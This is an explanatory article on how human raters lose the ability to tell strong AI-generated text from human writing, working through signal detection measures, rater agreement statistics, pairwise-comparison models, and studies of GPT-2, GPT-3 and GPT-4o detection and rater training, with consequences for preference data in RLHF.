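# When human raters can no longer tell strong AI text apart: evidence and consequences for preference data

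## What does it mean for human evaluation to lose discriminative power?

Human evaluation of generated text means asking people to judge what a language model has written. Researchers use it to compare models and to check whether a new version improves on the last one. Developers use it to collect preference data for training chatbots. The judges, called raters, are often crowd workers paid a small fee per task. Many are non-expert raters, with no special training in the task, the subject or the typical features of AI text.

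A judging procedure has discriminative power to the extent that it gives different verdicts on texts that really differ. When machine text was clumsy, there was little reason to worry about this because almost anyone could see its flaws. By 2021, ordinary readers in some experiments did no better than chance at telling machine text from human writing. A related problem, which affects training more directly, arises when a rater must choose between two good machine outputs.

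People evaluate text because no program does it well enough. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) explains that there is no good automatic way to encode much of what makes text read as well as a person's. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on testing applications built on language models, gives rough figures from earlier studies. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text matches a reference text, correlates with human labels at 0.40 to 0.60, and a language model acting as judge reaches 0.70 to 0.85. Human evaluation is given 1.0 only because it is the baseline for the other two. An automatic judge tuned to match human labels will tend to share the raters' blind spots, and a high correlation with those labels will not reveal them.

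### The judging tasks

In an authorship judgement, the rater reads a text and decides whether a person or a machine wrote it. The idea goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by whether a questioner can tell it from a human. Clark and colleagues gave each rater five passages and a four-point scale running from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated", then grouped the answers into two categories. The task is appealing because the researcher knows who wrote each passage and can mark each answer right or wrong.

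Rating on a scale has no answer key. The rater gives one output a mark, typically from 1 to 5, for overall quality or for separate criteria such as grammar and coherence. Marks for separate criteria are often less independent than they seem. Clark and colleagues cite earlier studies in which these marks rose and fell together, so raters may give a fluent text a higher mark for coherence than it deserves.

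In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that raters often agree more in these comparisons than when they give absolute scores, because choosing is easier than scoring. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) used a variant without prompts. Nine raters saw anonymous 35-word openings from two sources and chose the more fluent, natural and coherent one, or skipped the pair. From the 300 usable judgements, which covered twelve trained generators and a sample of real text, the paper calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by wins and losses.

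### Naming the source, ranking quality, finding errors

Recognising AI text, comparing it with human writing, and choosing between two AI outputs draw on different abilities, and a rater can have one without the others. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may recognise the phrases it often uses within a sentence, yet be unsure whether its essay is better than a student's. The same person may have good grounds for preferring one output to another when both are known to be machine-written.

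Finding errors is also a different task from ranking answers. An answer with the wrong dose of a medicine reads as smoothly as one with the right dose. Clark and colleagues observe that the errors of strong models are often in the content, as false facts or contradictions of the context, while a hurried reader can assess fluency most easily. Crowd workers have an incentive to hurry. A rater who misses the wrong dose can still rank the two answers with confidence and get the order backwards. A careful reader, meanwhile, can find a wrong date in one text and a missing step in the other and be unable to say which is worse.

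Raters who perform at chance when identifying who or what wrote a text may still be able to rank texts by quality, and they may produce a stable ranking without checking the facts.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and bias

Suppose a rater reads ten texts, each equally likely to come from a person or a model, and correctly names the source of seven. Accuracy is 70 per cent, against 50 for guessing, but this is weak evidence of skill because someone guessing at random would get seven or more right about one time in six. The same accuracy on 100 texts is much stronger evidence, because random guessing would get 70 or more right only about once in 25,000 attempts.

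Accuracy also doesn't show what kind of errors a rater makes, which takes two separate rates. With "machine" as the positive answer, the true positive rate, or hit rate, is the share of machine texts that the rater calls machine. The false positive rate, or false-alarm rate, is the share of human texts that she calls machine. If a rater sees 50 texts of each kind and answers "machine" for 17 of the machine texts and 17 of the human ones, her accuracy is exactly 50 per cent. Because both rates are 34 per cent, her answers carry no information about the source. But she answers "human" about two times in three, and this tendency to favour one answer regardless of the text is called response bias.

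Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, pulls the two things apart. It treats each text as producing some inner impression of machine-likeness, which varies from text to text and from moment to moment. The rater answers "machine" when the impression passes a threshold of her own choosing. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression from machine text and the average impression from human text, in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

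d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The bias measure c is negative for a rater who leans towards "machine" and positive for one who leans towards "human". The rater with 17 and 17 has a d′ of 0 and a c of about 0.41. For an unbiased rater, 55 per cent accuracy corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.25.

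Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example in which accuracy is misleading. Two people take a memory test in which they label faces "old" or "new". One calls 84 per cent of the old faces and 16 per cent of the new ones old, and so scores 84 per cent correct. The other says "old" more readily, for 98 per cent of the old faces and 50 per cent of the new, and scores 74 per cent. Both have a d′ of about 2, meaning that their memories separate old from new equally well, so the ten-point difference in accuracy comes entirely from bias. If a study of AI text reports only accuracy, a difference in scores could likewise reflect bias. However, d′ is itself free of bias only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful.

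### Agreement between raters

Quality judgements rarely have an answer key, so researchers fall back on whether raters agree with each other. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who both say "human" most of the time will often coincide by accident. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers sort ten items into 0 and 1. They agree on six items and disagree on four, or 40 per cent. Because 14 of their 20 answers are 0, pairing the answers at random would produce disagreement on 44.2 per cent of items, only slightly more. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095.

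Krippendorff notes that alpha falls to 0 when observers cannot distinguish the items, so a low alpha is a natural but imperfect sign of lost discriminative power. Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong if they trust the same misleading cue, and they can disagree because they have firm but opposite tastes, even though they can tell the items apart.

### A model of the noisy rater

The standard model of pairwise comparison comes from *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. A person who repeatedly compares the same two things, such as two handwriting specimens, does not always give the same answer, so Thurstone treated each perceived quality as a typical value plus a random error.

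Applied to text, the model runs as follows. Output A has a higher quality than output B, by a gap Δ. The rater perceives each output's quality plus noise with standard deviation σ, and picks whichever looks better at that moment. The difference between the two perceptions is on average Δ. If the two errors are independent, their variances add up to 2σ², so the difference has a standard deviation of σ√2. The rater chooses correctly whenever the perceived difference comes out above zero, which happens with probability

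P(better output chosen) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a point. A gap of one σ gives Φ(0.71), about 76 per cent correct. A gap of a tenth of σ gives Φ(0.07), about 53 per cent.

The ratio Δ/σ is the same quantity as d′, and Stanislaw and Todorov use the same formula to convert d′ into the expected score on a two-way choice. Both of Wixted's subjects, with a d′ of about 2, should get roughly 92 per cent right if they see an old and a new face side by side. The threshold that made one of them look worse plays no part there, since the only task is to pick the stronger impression. (A rater can still favour whichever item comes first, which is why careful studies vary the order.)

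The model also predicts how much raters agree. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and the order of the outputs is random, alpha over many pairs with the same gap approaches (2p − 1)², where p is the chance that a rater chooses the better output.

| Gap Δ | Better output chosen | Two raters agree | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 92% | 86% | 0.71 |
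| 1σ | 76% | 64% | 0.27 |
| 0.5σ | 64% | 54% | 0.08 |
| 0.1σ | 53% | 50% | below 0.01 |

Agreement falls sharply well before accuracy does. At a gap of half a σ, raters are right 64 per cent of the time, which is enough to identify the better of two models over many judgements, but alpha is already down to 0.08. Even 53 per cent accuracy is better than chance. In a later paper, *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method*, Thurstone expects a slight majority to favour the better of two specimens that differ slightly.

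Only the ratio of Δ to σ enters the formula, so discriminative power can vanish in two ways. The gap Δ may shrink because the outputs have become about equally good, or the noise σ may grow because the rater is tired, in a hurry or lacks the knowledge to judge the text. A gap of one σ for an attentive reader is a tenth of a σ for a reader ten times as noisy. The votes look the same in both cases, but a better rater would help only in the second. The ratings in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* show how hard it is to tell the two cases apart. Neighbouring models came out only a few Elo points apart, and the paper treats them as statistically comparable. They may be equally good, but the ratings may also have been too limited to show a difference, since raters saw only 35 words of texts that ran to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 300 judgements spread over 78 possible pairs make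 about four per pair.

The noise need not be equal for both outputs. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, also by Thurstone, includes a case where the better specimen has one and a half times the noise of the weaker one. If the gap equals the weaker specimen's σ, raters choose correctly 71 per cent of the time, instead of 76 per cent with equal noise. Errors can also be correlated. A rater in a generous mood marks both specimens up, and the generosity cancels in a direct comparison. With equal noise and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, a one-σ gap gives 84 per cent correct. This may partly explain why pairwise comparisons tend to produce better agreement than separate marks.

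Two of the model's assumptions matter for text. The first is that quality lies on a single scale. Thurstone thought it safe to pool the judgements of a group unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Raters of chatbot answers may well be split like that. If half of them want brevity and half want detail, the vote comes out even although every rater sees the difference clearly. The second assumption is that there are no ties, so any perceived difference, however tiny, produces a verdict in its direction. Thurstone conceded that this is probably not quite correct for very small differences, such as those in a near-equal pair, where the gap is at or below what the rater can perceive.

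### From pairwise labels to training

Work on language models mostly uses a close relative, the Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Each output i has a score r, and

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives this from a simpler form in which each output has a positive strength p and output i wins with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). An output three times as strong as the other wins 75 per cent of the time. The score r is the logarithm of that strength. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every output's score changes nothing. A difference of 1 gives a win rate of 73 per cent and a difference of 0.1 gives 52.5 per cent. The curve behaves much like Thurstone's, with one σ worth about 1.15 points, and has the same ambiguity, since noisier raters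 pull the fitted scores of the same outputs closer together.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on these comparisons. In Lambert's outline, developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect pairs of outputs, labeled with the one a rater preferred, and fit a reward model that gives a single score to an output and its prompt. The fitting minimizes −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output) under the Bradley–Terry formula, which pushes the chosen output's score above the other's. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same kind of loss to the language model itself. An output's score is then how much more probable the model makes it than a frozen copy of the starting model does.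 According to Lambert, the most common practice is to keep only the direction of each preference and drop its strength. A label from a rater who was almost guessing therefore counts the same in the loss as one from a rater who saw a clear winner.

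## How well could people tell GPT-2 and GPT-3 text from human writing?

Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups asked people to tell machine text from human writing, and the reported accuracy fell from about two thirds to one half. Most of the studies used two OpenAI models. GPT-2, from 2019, had up to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion. The experiments also differed in who the raters were and what they read, which makes the size of the fall less certain.

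### Product reviews from older generators

In *Judge the Judges*, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) tested twelve text generators, all older than GPT-2. They mixed 1,800 machine-written product reviews with 1,800 real Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films. They recruited 900 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and each worker labelled ten real and ten fake reviews.

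Five workers judged each review. Their individual verdicts were right 66.6 per cent of the time, and their majority verdicts 72.6 per cent.

Workers recognised 79 per cent of the human reviews but only 54 per cent of the machine ones. Their hit rate for machine text was therefore 0.54 and their false-alarm rate 0.21, which give a d′ of about 0.9 and a c of about 0.35. They could tell the two kinds of review apart to some extent, but they were clearly biased towards answering "human". Majority voting did little to reduce this bias. The majority recognised 88 per cent of the human reviews and 57 per cent of the machine ones, so about three quarters of the gain came on the human reviews, which workers already judged well.

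Gârbacea and colleagues also trained seven automatic classifiers for the same task, and four of them beat the workers. Reviews from the generators with the least varied output were the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for classifiers. A classifier trained on thousands of a program's outputs can pick up that the program keeps writing much the same review, which a worker who reads ten fake reviews from assorted sources has no way to notice.

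### GPT-2 and the choice of words

A similar split between people and machines appeared with GPT-2, and its cause was easier to trace. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling method then picks one. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) compared three sampling methods on the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Untruncated sampling draws from the whole vocabulary, including very unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, here 40. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total, here 0.96.

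Raters read the first 16 tokens of an excerpt, guessed its source, then saw twice as much text and guessed again, until they had read all 192 tokens. Half of the excerpts were human writing from the web. The researchers first gave the task to Mechanical Turk workers, whose accuracy was around 50 per cent even on the full excerpts. More than 70 per cent of these workers' "definitely" answers were "definitely human". The researchers then gave the task to 22 university students, after going through ten examples with them as a group. The students' accuracy on the full excerpts was 71.4 per cent.

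Later papers often quote that 71.4 per cent as the figure for GPT-2, but untrained workers were close to guessing on the same texts. The ten examples may not explain the whole difference, since the students also seem to have paid more attention. Some excerpts contained a hidden instruction to select a particular answer, which the students followed 92 per cent of the time and the workers 83 per cent.

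The students found top-k text hardest to identify, with 64 per cent accuracy, against 71 per cent for untruncated and 77 per cent for nucleus sampling. The best automatic classifier was most accurate on top-k text, at 88 per cent, against 79 and 81 per cent for the other two. Top-k sampling rules out the odd word choices that readers notice, but it overuses common words, which people are bad at noticing and a classifier can detect by counting. At the first token of a text, top-k sampling put 80 per cent of its probability on 500 common tokens, while human writers spread the same share over at least 1,100.

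Both the classifier and the students did better on longer excerpts. The classifier's accuracy rose from 55 per cent on the shortest excerpts generated with nucleus or untruncated sampling to about 81 per cent on the longest. The students mostly mistook machine text for human writing when excerpts were short, but the two kinds of error became about equally common as excerpts got longer. Short texts therefore make raters less accurate and more inclined to answer "human".

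Among students who judged at least 30 full excerpts, accuracy ranged from 58 to 85 per cent. Two randomly chosen students agreed on 59 per cent of excerpts, about the rate expected if each were right 71.4 per cent of the time and their errors were independent (0.714² + 0.286² ≈ 0.59).

### GPT-3's news articles

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, also tested whether people could tell model-written news articles from human ones. Eight models of increasing size wrote articles of about 200 words from the titles and subtitles of 25 articles on the news site newser.com. Each model first received three real news articles as examples. A program then picked, from five attempts, the one closest in length to the human article, so nobody could select the most convincing output by hand.

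A different group of about 80 people in the United States took the quiz for each model. Each title appeared with its real article in one version of the quiz and a machine-written article in the other, so participants couldn't use the topic to tell which articles were machine-written. They answered on a five-point scale with "I don't know" in the middle, and the accuracy figures exclude those answers. Another group read articles from a deliberately bad control model, which had no examples to follow and chose its words more randomly.

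| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Control, 160 million | 86% | 83–90% |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 52% | 49–54% |

Participants' accuracy falls as model size increases, though not smoothly. It drops sharply after the smallest model, stays near 60 per cent over most of the range and drops again for the two largest. The 760-million-parameter model doesn't fit this pattern. This may be because of who took that quiz, since 24 of its 81 participants failed a screening question, more than in any other group.

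The control shows that this sort of participant, at this rate of pay, could do the task when the text was bad enough. People also didn't give up as the task got harder. They spent more time on each article from the larger models and still did worse.

Brown and colleagues then tested longer texts, using twelve Reuters stories and GPT-3 versions of about 500 words. Raters' accuracy was again 52 per cent for GPT-3 (interval 48 to 57), and it was 88 per cent for the control model.

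Accuracy averaged 52 per cent but varied between articles, so the average does not show that people were guessing at random on each one. For the most convincing GPT-3 article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, accuracy was only 12 per cent, so most of those who gave a verdict thought a human had written it. For the least convincing, it was 61 per cent. The paper gives one accuracy figure per model, with no separate rates for human and machine articles, so readers cannot work out how much a general tendency to answer "human" contributed to these results.

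### Stories, news and recipes

Clark and colleagues reported those separate rates a year later. They recruited 780 Mechanical Turk workers, gave them no training, and assigned 130 to each combination of model (GPT-2 or GPT-3) and kind of text (stories, news articles or recipes). Each worker rated five texts on the four-point scale described earlier and explained each rating. Every text opened with some human writing in bold, which workers were told to ignore.

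Accuracy was 57.9 per cent for GPT-2 and 49.9 per cent for GPT-3. On GPT-2, raters reached 62 per cent on the kind of text they judged best. On GPT-3, they did no better than chance on any of the three:

| GPT-3 texts | Accuracy | Machine texts called machine | All answers that were "human" | All answers that were "definitely" | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 48% | 36% | 62% | 48% | 0.03 |
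| News | 51% | 37% | 66% | 52% | 0.05 |
| Recipes | 50% | 34% | 66% | 51% | 0.00 |

The workers answered "human" about two-thirds of the time. The published precision (the share of "machine" answers that were right) implies that they called about 40 per cent of the human stories machine-generated, 32 per cent of the human news and 34 per cent of the human recipes. The rates for GPT-3's texts were similar, so d′ is roughly −0.1 for stories, 0.1 for news and 0 for recipes. The bias towards "human", measured by c, is between 0.3 and 0.4, about the same as for the 2019 review raters, but those raters had a d′ of 0.9.

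Workers made 1,950 judgements of the GPT-3 set. If these were independent, the margin of error on the 49.9 per cent is about two points either way, so the workers' average ability to tell the texts apart could be at most very slight, with a d′ of around 0.1. The true margin is somewhat wider because each worker made five judgements.

Workers were less accurate with GPT-3 but no less confident, choosing "definitely" for about half of the texts, much as they had with GPT-2. For a researcher who saw only the ratings, the alphas near 0 would have been the only sign that the ratings carried almost no information.

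### What the raters went by

Clark and colleagues classified the reasons in 150 of the untrained workers' explanations for their verdicts. Of these reasons, 47 per cent concerned form, such as grammar, spelling, level of detail or whether the text suited its genre. Another 25 per cent concerned content (whether the text was true, consistent and sensible), and 28 per cent were beliefs about what machines can do. The workers therefore relied more on form, where GPT-3 was strongest, than on content.

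They also drew opposite conclusions from the same features. Some took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a poor program, and others took them as a sign of a fallible person. One worker thought an article's many facts made it look machine-generated, while another took extensive detail as proof that a human wrote the text.

Workers also gave opposite reasons for judging a text to be human. One attributed a missing comma to a human writer because "a computer would know better", while another thought no bot could produce correct grammar and punctuation. With beliefs like these, almost any text can pass as human, which may partly explain why workers chose "human" so often. Several comments show that some workers expected little of a machine. One ruled it out because the text mentioned love, and another because the article quoted someone and an AI cannot conduct interviews, although GPT-3 could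 make up the quotation.

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, measured how much such beliefs reduce accuracy. Their participants judged short personal profiles of the kind found on Airbnb, dating sites and freelance platforms. Versions of GPT-2 and a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, adapted to real profiles, had written half of them. Participants were right between 50 and 52 per cent of the time. A separate group of workers marked whether each profile was nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without guessing who had written it. A simple rule that labelled a profile machine-written if at least a third of these workers had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8 per cent of the time.

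People could therefore see some of the differences between the two kinds of text, but when judging authorship they combined these useful signs with misleading ones. Grammatical problems were more common in the human profiles (20 per cent against 15), yet raters took them as a sign of machine writing. They made the same mistake with long words and rare word pairs. Because many raters shared these habits, they agreed with each other slightly more often than chance, even though their accuracy was barely above chance.

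In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) found much the same about grammar, using a game for university students. Players read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to spot where a model had taken over from the human author. They earned up to five points for a guess at or soon after the switch. Players who gave grammar as their reason averaged 1.8 points, the lowest for any of the reasons offered, while those who cited a breach of common sense averaged 2.6.

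### Could better conditions have changed the result?

The texts in Clark and colleagues' experiment were short, and many broke off mid-passage to fit a word limit. More text had helped the students identify GPT-2's writing, so longer passages might have helped these raters too. The 500-word news test is evidence against this for news, since accuracy stayed at 52 per cent. But it had only twelve articles per quiz, and its interval reaches 57 per cent. Raters might also do better on a story of several thousand words, where the plot has to stay consistent.

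Low effort may also explain some of the raters' mistakes. Clark and colleagues paid a rate they estimated at 10 dollars an hour, and workers on Mechanical Turk earn more by finishing sooner. Jakesch and colleagues offered half of the people in their dating experiment a bonus of 3 dollars, on top of a base payment of 1.40 dollars, for judging at least nine of twelve profiles correctly. The bonus made no difference, but a bonus can only increase effort, which doesn't help people who look for the wrong signs. Attention clearly plays some part. In Dugan and colleagues' game, players who took longer scored higher. As a check, some passages in the game switched to an unrelated news article instead of machine text, and players averaged only 2.75 points out of five on those.

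Some of the human writing was also rough. The stories came from amateur writers on the discussion site Reddit, and careless human writing can easily look like machine output. This may be why workers suspected the human stories slightly more often than GPT-3's. Similarly, the human web excerpts that raters mistook for machine text in Ippolito and colleagues' study often contained leftover formatting from the original page. But the news articles in Clark and colleagues' experiment came from local newspapers, and accuracy on them was only 51 per cent, so rough human writing cannot explain the overall result.

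A more serious limit is that Brown and colleagues told raters not to look anything up. They name factual errors as one sign of a machine-written article, because GPT-3 had no information about the events behind the titles it received. Raters with a search engine would probably have found the test easier.

Raters who read closely also found differences that raters making quick judgments had missed. For *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers $40 to complete a qualifying course, then $3.50 per paragraph to mark each error they saw. The workers were not told whether a person or a model had written the text. They marked more incoherence and more breaches of common sense in GPT-3's news paragraphs than in human ones.

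The number of errors raters found depended heavily on the sampling settings. When GPT-3 always took the most likely next word, its text had more errors than that of the largest GPT-2. Adding a penalty for repeating words reduced its errors to the level of human writing. A detection score for GPT-3 therefore applies to the particular settings used.

### Why the figures do not form one curve

The scores of 66.6, 71.4, 57.9, 52 and 49.9 per cent are not reliable evidence of a steady decline in people's ability to recognise machine text. Clark and colleagues warn that their results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, and the GPT-2 scores show why. Students who had already seen ten examples scored 71.4 per cent, while untrained workers scored about 50 on the same excerpts. Other untrained workers, in Clark and colleagues' study, scored 57.9 on different texts from a larger GPT-2.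 The spread between these groups is more than twice the eight-point gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in Clark and colleagues' comparison.

Comparisons within a single study are safer because the task and the type of rater stay the same. Their results are consistent enough to conclude with fair confidence that ordinary readers found text from better models harder to recognise. Accuracy fell by 24 percentage points from the smallest to the largest model in the news test, and by eight points from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in Clark and colleagues' experiment. Dugan and colleagues' players also found the largest GPT-2 harder to spot than the smallest, although an extra round with GPT-3 was inconclusive. The size of the effect depends on the readers and the task, and near-chance results have remained common with newer models. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices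 from 2025 and 2026 and found accuracy mostly near 50 per cent, but did not pool the results because the designs differed too much.

An average near 50 per cent also leaves open whether a few people can do much better. Each worker judged only five texts, which is too few to tell. Someone guessing at random has about a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four of five right, so if all 390 workers who judged the GPT-3 set had guessed, about 73 would have scored that well. A few skilled readers would be hard to distinguish from the lucky guessers. For later models, *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports near-chance accuracy for non-experts but high accuracy for five expert raters who had received no additional training.

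## Does training raters restore their ability?

The workers who did no better than chance on GPT-3's texts had no training, and many held false beliefs about what machines can write. Clark and colleagues then tested training on the same texts with 1,170 new workers, and their best method raised accuracy to 55 per cent. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-written, cites this result as evidence that training does not close the gap. That is fair for a few minutes' training on a crowdsourcing site. People who practised for longer and were told the right answer each time have done better in some experiments, but not in all.

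### Three brief trainings

Clark and colleagues tested three training methods, with 130 workers for each combination of method and text type. After training, each worker judged five texts, as the untrained workers had.

The instructions training was a short list of advice that workers could easily skip. It told them to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them. The advice drew partly on a pilot study in which the most accurate raters paid attention to repetition and seldom mentioned style.

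In the examples training, workers guessed the source of three practice texts. After each guess, they saw the correct answer and a short explanation, for instance that a machine-written story was repetitive and didn't seem to go anywhere. The comparison training paired each of the same three texts with one from the other source that had the same opening, and workers had to pick the machine-written one. Pay rose from $1.25 to $1.75 for the examples training and $2.25 for the comparison training because of the extra reading.

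| Training | Overall accuracy | Stories | News | Recipes | Answers that were "human" | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 48% | 51% | 50% | 62–66% | 0.00–0.05 |
| Instructions | 52% | 50% | 56% | 50% | 58–68% | 0.05–0.11 |
| Examples | 55% | 57% | 53% | 56% | 54–58% | 0.05–0.06 |
| Comparison | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% | 48–54% | 0.06–0.08 |

Only the examples training produced a significant improvement overall. The gains were 8.6 points on stories, 6.2 on recipes and 1.9 on news, none of them significant on its own. These separate results are weak evidence against the training, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a real gain of five points in one kind of text. Each group made 650 judgements, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is more than five points, even before correcting for multiple comparisons.

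The examples did change what workers looked at. In a sample of 150 explanations from each condition, reasons about content rose from 25 per cent of the total before training to 50 per cent after it. Reasons about form fell from 47 to 33 per cent, and beliefs about what machines can do fell from 28 to 18 per cent. Clark and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved most on stories because the examples helped dispel the idea that machines cannot be creative.

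Paying attention to better cues did not make the workers agree. The highest alpha in the experiment, 0.11, came from workers who read the instructions and then judged stories, and their accuracy was 50 per cent. The shared list of cues may have made their answers more similar without making them more accurate. Training with examples also raised confidence more than accuracy. Workers trained this way chose "definitely" for about 65 per cent of the texts, compared with about half for untrained workers. This was an increase of some fourteen points, while accuracy rose by five.

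### Separating sensitivity from bias

Trained workers also called more texts machine-generated, so part of the change could be a shift in bias. The published figures are enough to check this. When half of the texts are machine-written, accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of human texts that raters correctly call human. Rearranged, that gives

false-alarm rate = 1 + hit rate − 2 × accuracy

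For stories, workers who had done the examples training had a hit rate of 0.53 and an accuracy of 0.57, so their false-alarm rate was 1 + 0.53 − 1.14 = 0.39, almost the same as the untrained workers' 0.40. The formulas for sensitivity and bias then give:

| Stories | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.36 | 0.40 | −0.358 + 0.253 ≈ −0.1 | 0.31 |
| Examples | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.075 + 0.279 ≈ 0.35 | 0.10 |

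Workers' bias towards answering "human" fell by about two thirds, and they became somewhat able to tell AI-written stories from human-written ones.

If only the bias had moved, from 0.31 to 0.10, and d′ had stayed at −0.1, the hit rate would have risen from 36 to 44 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 40 to 48 per cent, leaving accuracy at 48 per cent. The actual hit rate was 53 per cent, so the shift in bias accounts for about half of the 17-point rise in machine stories caught. The gain in sensitivity accounts for the other half and for all of the improvement in accuracy. Reporting only the hit rate would therefore have made the training look about twice as effective as it was.

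The untrained workers' d′ of −0.1 on stories is probably due to sampling error, since nothing suggests that they were systematically wrong. With 650 judgements, the margin of error on each d′ is about ±0.2. Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from chance low scores among the untrained workers, and the true improvement could be closer to 0.3 than to 0.45.

Recipes show a similar pattern, with d′ rising from 0 to about 0.3 and c falling from 0.4 to a little over 0.1. For news, nearly all of the change is in bias. The hit rate rose from 37 to 45 per cent, but false alarms rose from about a third to 39 per cent, and d′ stayed between about 0.1 and 0.15. The comparison training had much the same effect on recipes. Those workers correctly identified 46 per cent of the machine recipes but mistook 44 per cent of the human ones for machine-written, so they had become more suspicious of all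 recipes.

Even the best of these results is modest. A d′ of 0.35 corresponds to 57 per cent accuracy for an unbiased rater who sees one text at a time, and about 60 per cent for one who sees a human text and a machine text side by side.

### Seventeen pairs with the answer after each

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) gave people more practice and no advice. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts in many genres, from blogs to fiction, and had it continue each one. Participants saw passages of about 100 words from GPT-4o's continuation and the human author's side by side. They said which was easier to read and which they thought a human had written, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Each of the 254 native Czech speakers judged 17 pairs drawn at random from 672, plus three attention-check pairs.

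The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One saw the correct label on both texts after every answer, while the other got no feedback until the end. Participants were right 65.1 per cent of the time with feedback (95 per cent interval 62.4 to 67.8) and 55.4 per cent without it (52.0 to 58.7).

The 55.4 per cent is in line with other recent results for untrained people. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that 1,054 participants performed at chance on news from six language models. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues measured about 59 per cent across ten genres.

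The 65 per cent is not directly comparable with Clark and colleagues' 55, because choosing between two texts is easier than judging one. Under the formula for two-way choices, 65.1 per cent corresponds to a d′ of about 0.55 and 55.4 per cent to about 0.2. An unbiased rater with a d′ of 0.55 would score about 61 per cent on single texts. The Czech participants still did better than the workers who had three examples, but by less than the raw percentages suggest. However, the 65.1 per cent is an average over the whole session, including the early trials, before anyone had learned anything.

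Accuracy in the feedback group rose as the session went on. In the researchers' regression, the odds of a correct answer grew by about 5 per cent with each trial. Compounded over the twenty trials, that would take a participant from 53 per cent correct to about 76 per cent. This is only an illustration, since the growth rate has a wide interval and average accuracy varied a good deal from trial to trial. The feedback group's consistent lead in the second half is better established. Practice alone brought no improvement in the group without feedback.

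The two groups differed more worryingly in how their confidence related to their accuracy. Although average confidence was almost the same, 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without, participants without feedback were less accurate when they were more confident. When they chose 7, the top of the scale, they were right less than half of the time. With feedback, answers at the top of the scale were mostly correct, but the regression for that group showed no significant relation between confidence and accuracy over the whole scale. Feedback clearly stopped higher confidence from going with lower accuracy, but the evidence that it made confidence a good guide to accuracy is less firm.

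Participants' mistaken belief that the more readable text tended to be the human one explains much of this. They found GPT-4o's text easier to read in about 70 per cent of pairs. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times higher when the human text seemed more readable. With feedback they were still more than three times higher, so seventeen corrections weakened the belief but did not remove it. Participants without feedback also associated AI with static, formal and highly cohesive prose, and did better when a pair matched those expectations. These associations had mostly disappeared in the feedback group.

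A few participants without feedback were wrong far more often than chance would explain. In signal detection terms, they were sensitive to the difference between the texts but had the labels the wrong way round. Seeing a handful of correct answers is enough to correct this, and nobody in the feedback group stayed consistently wrong.

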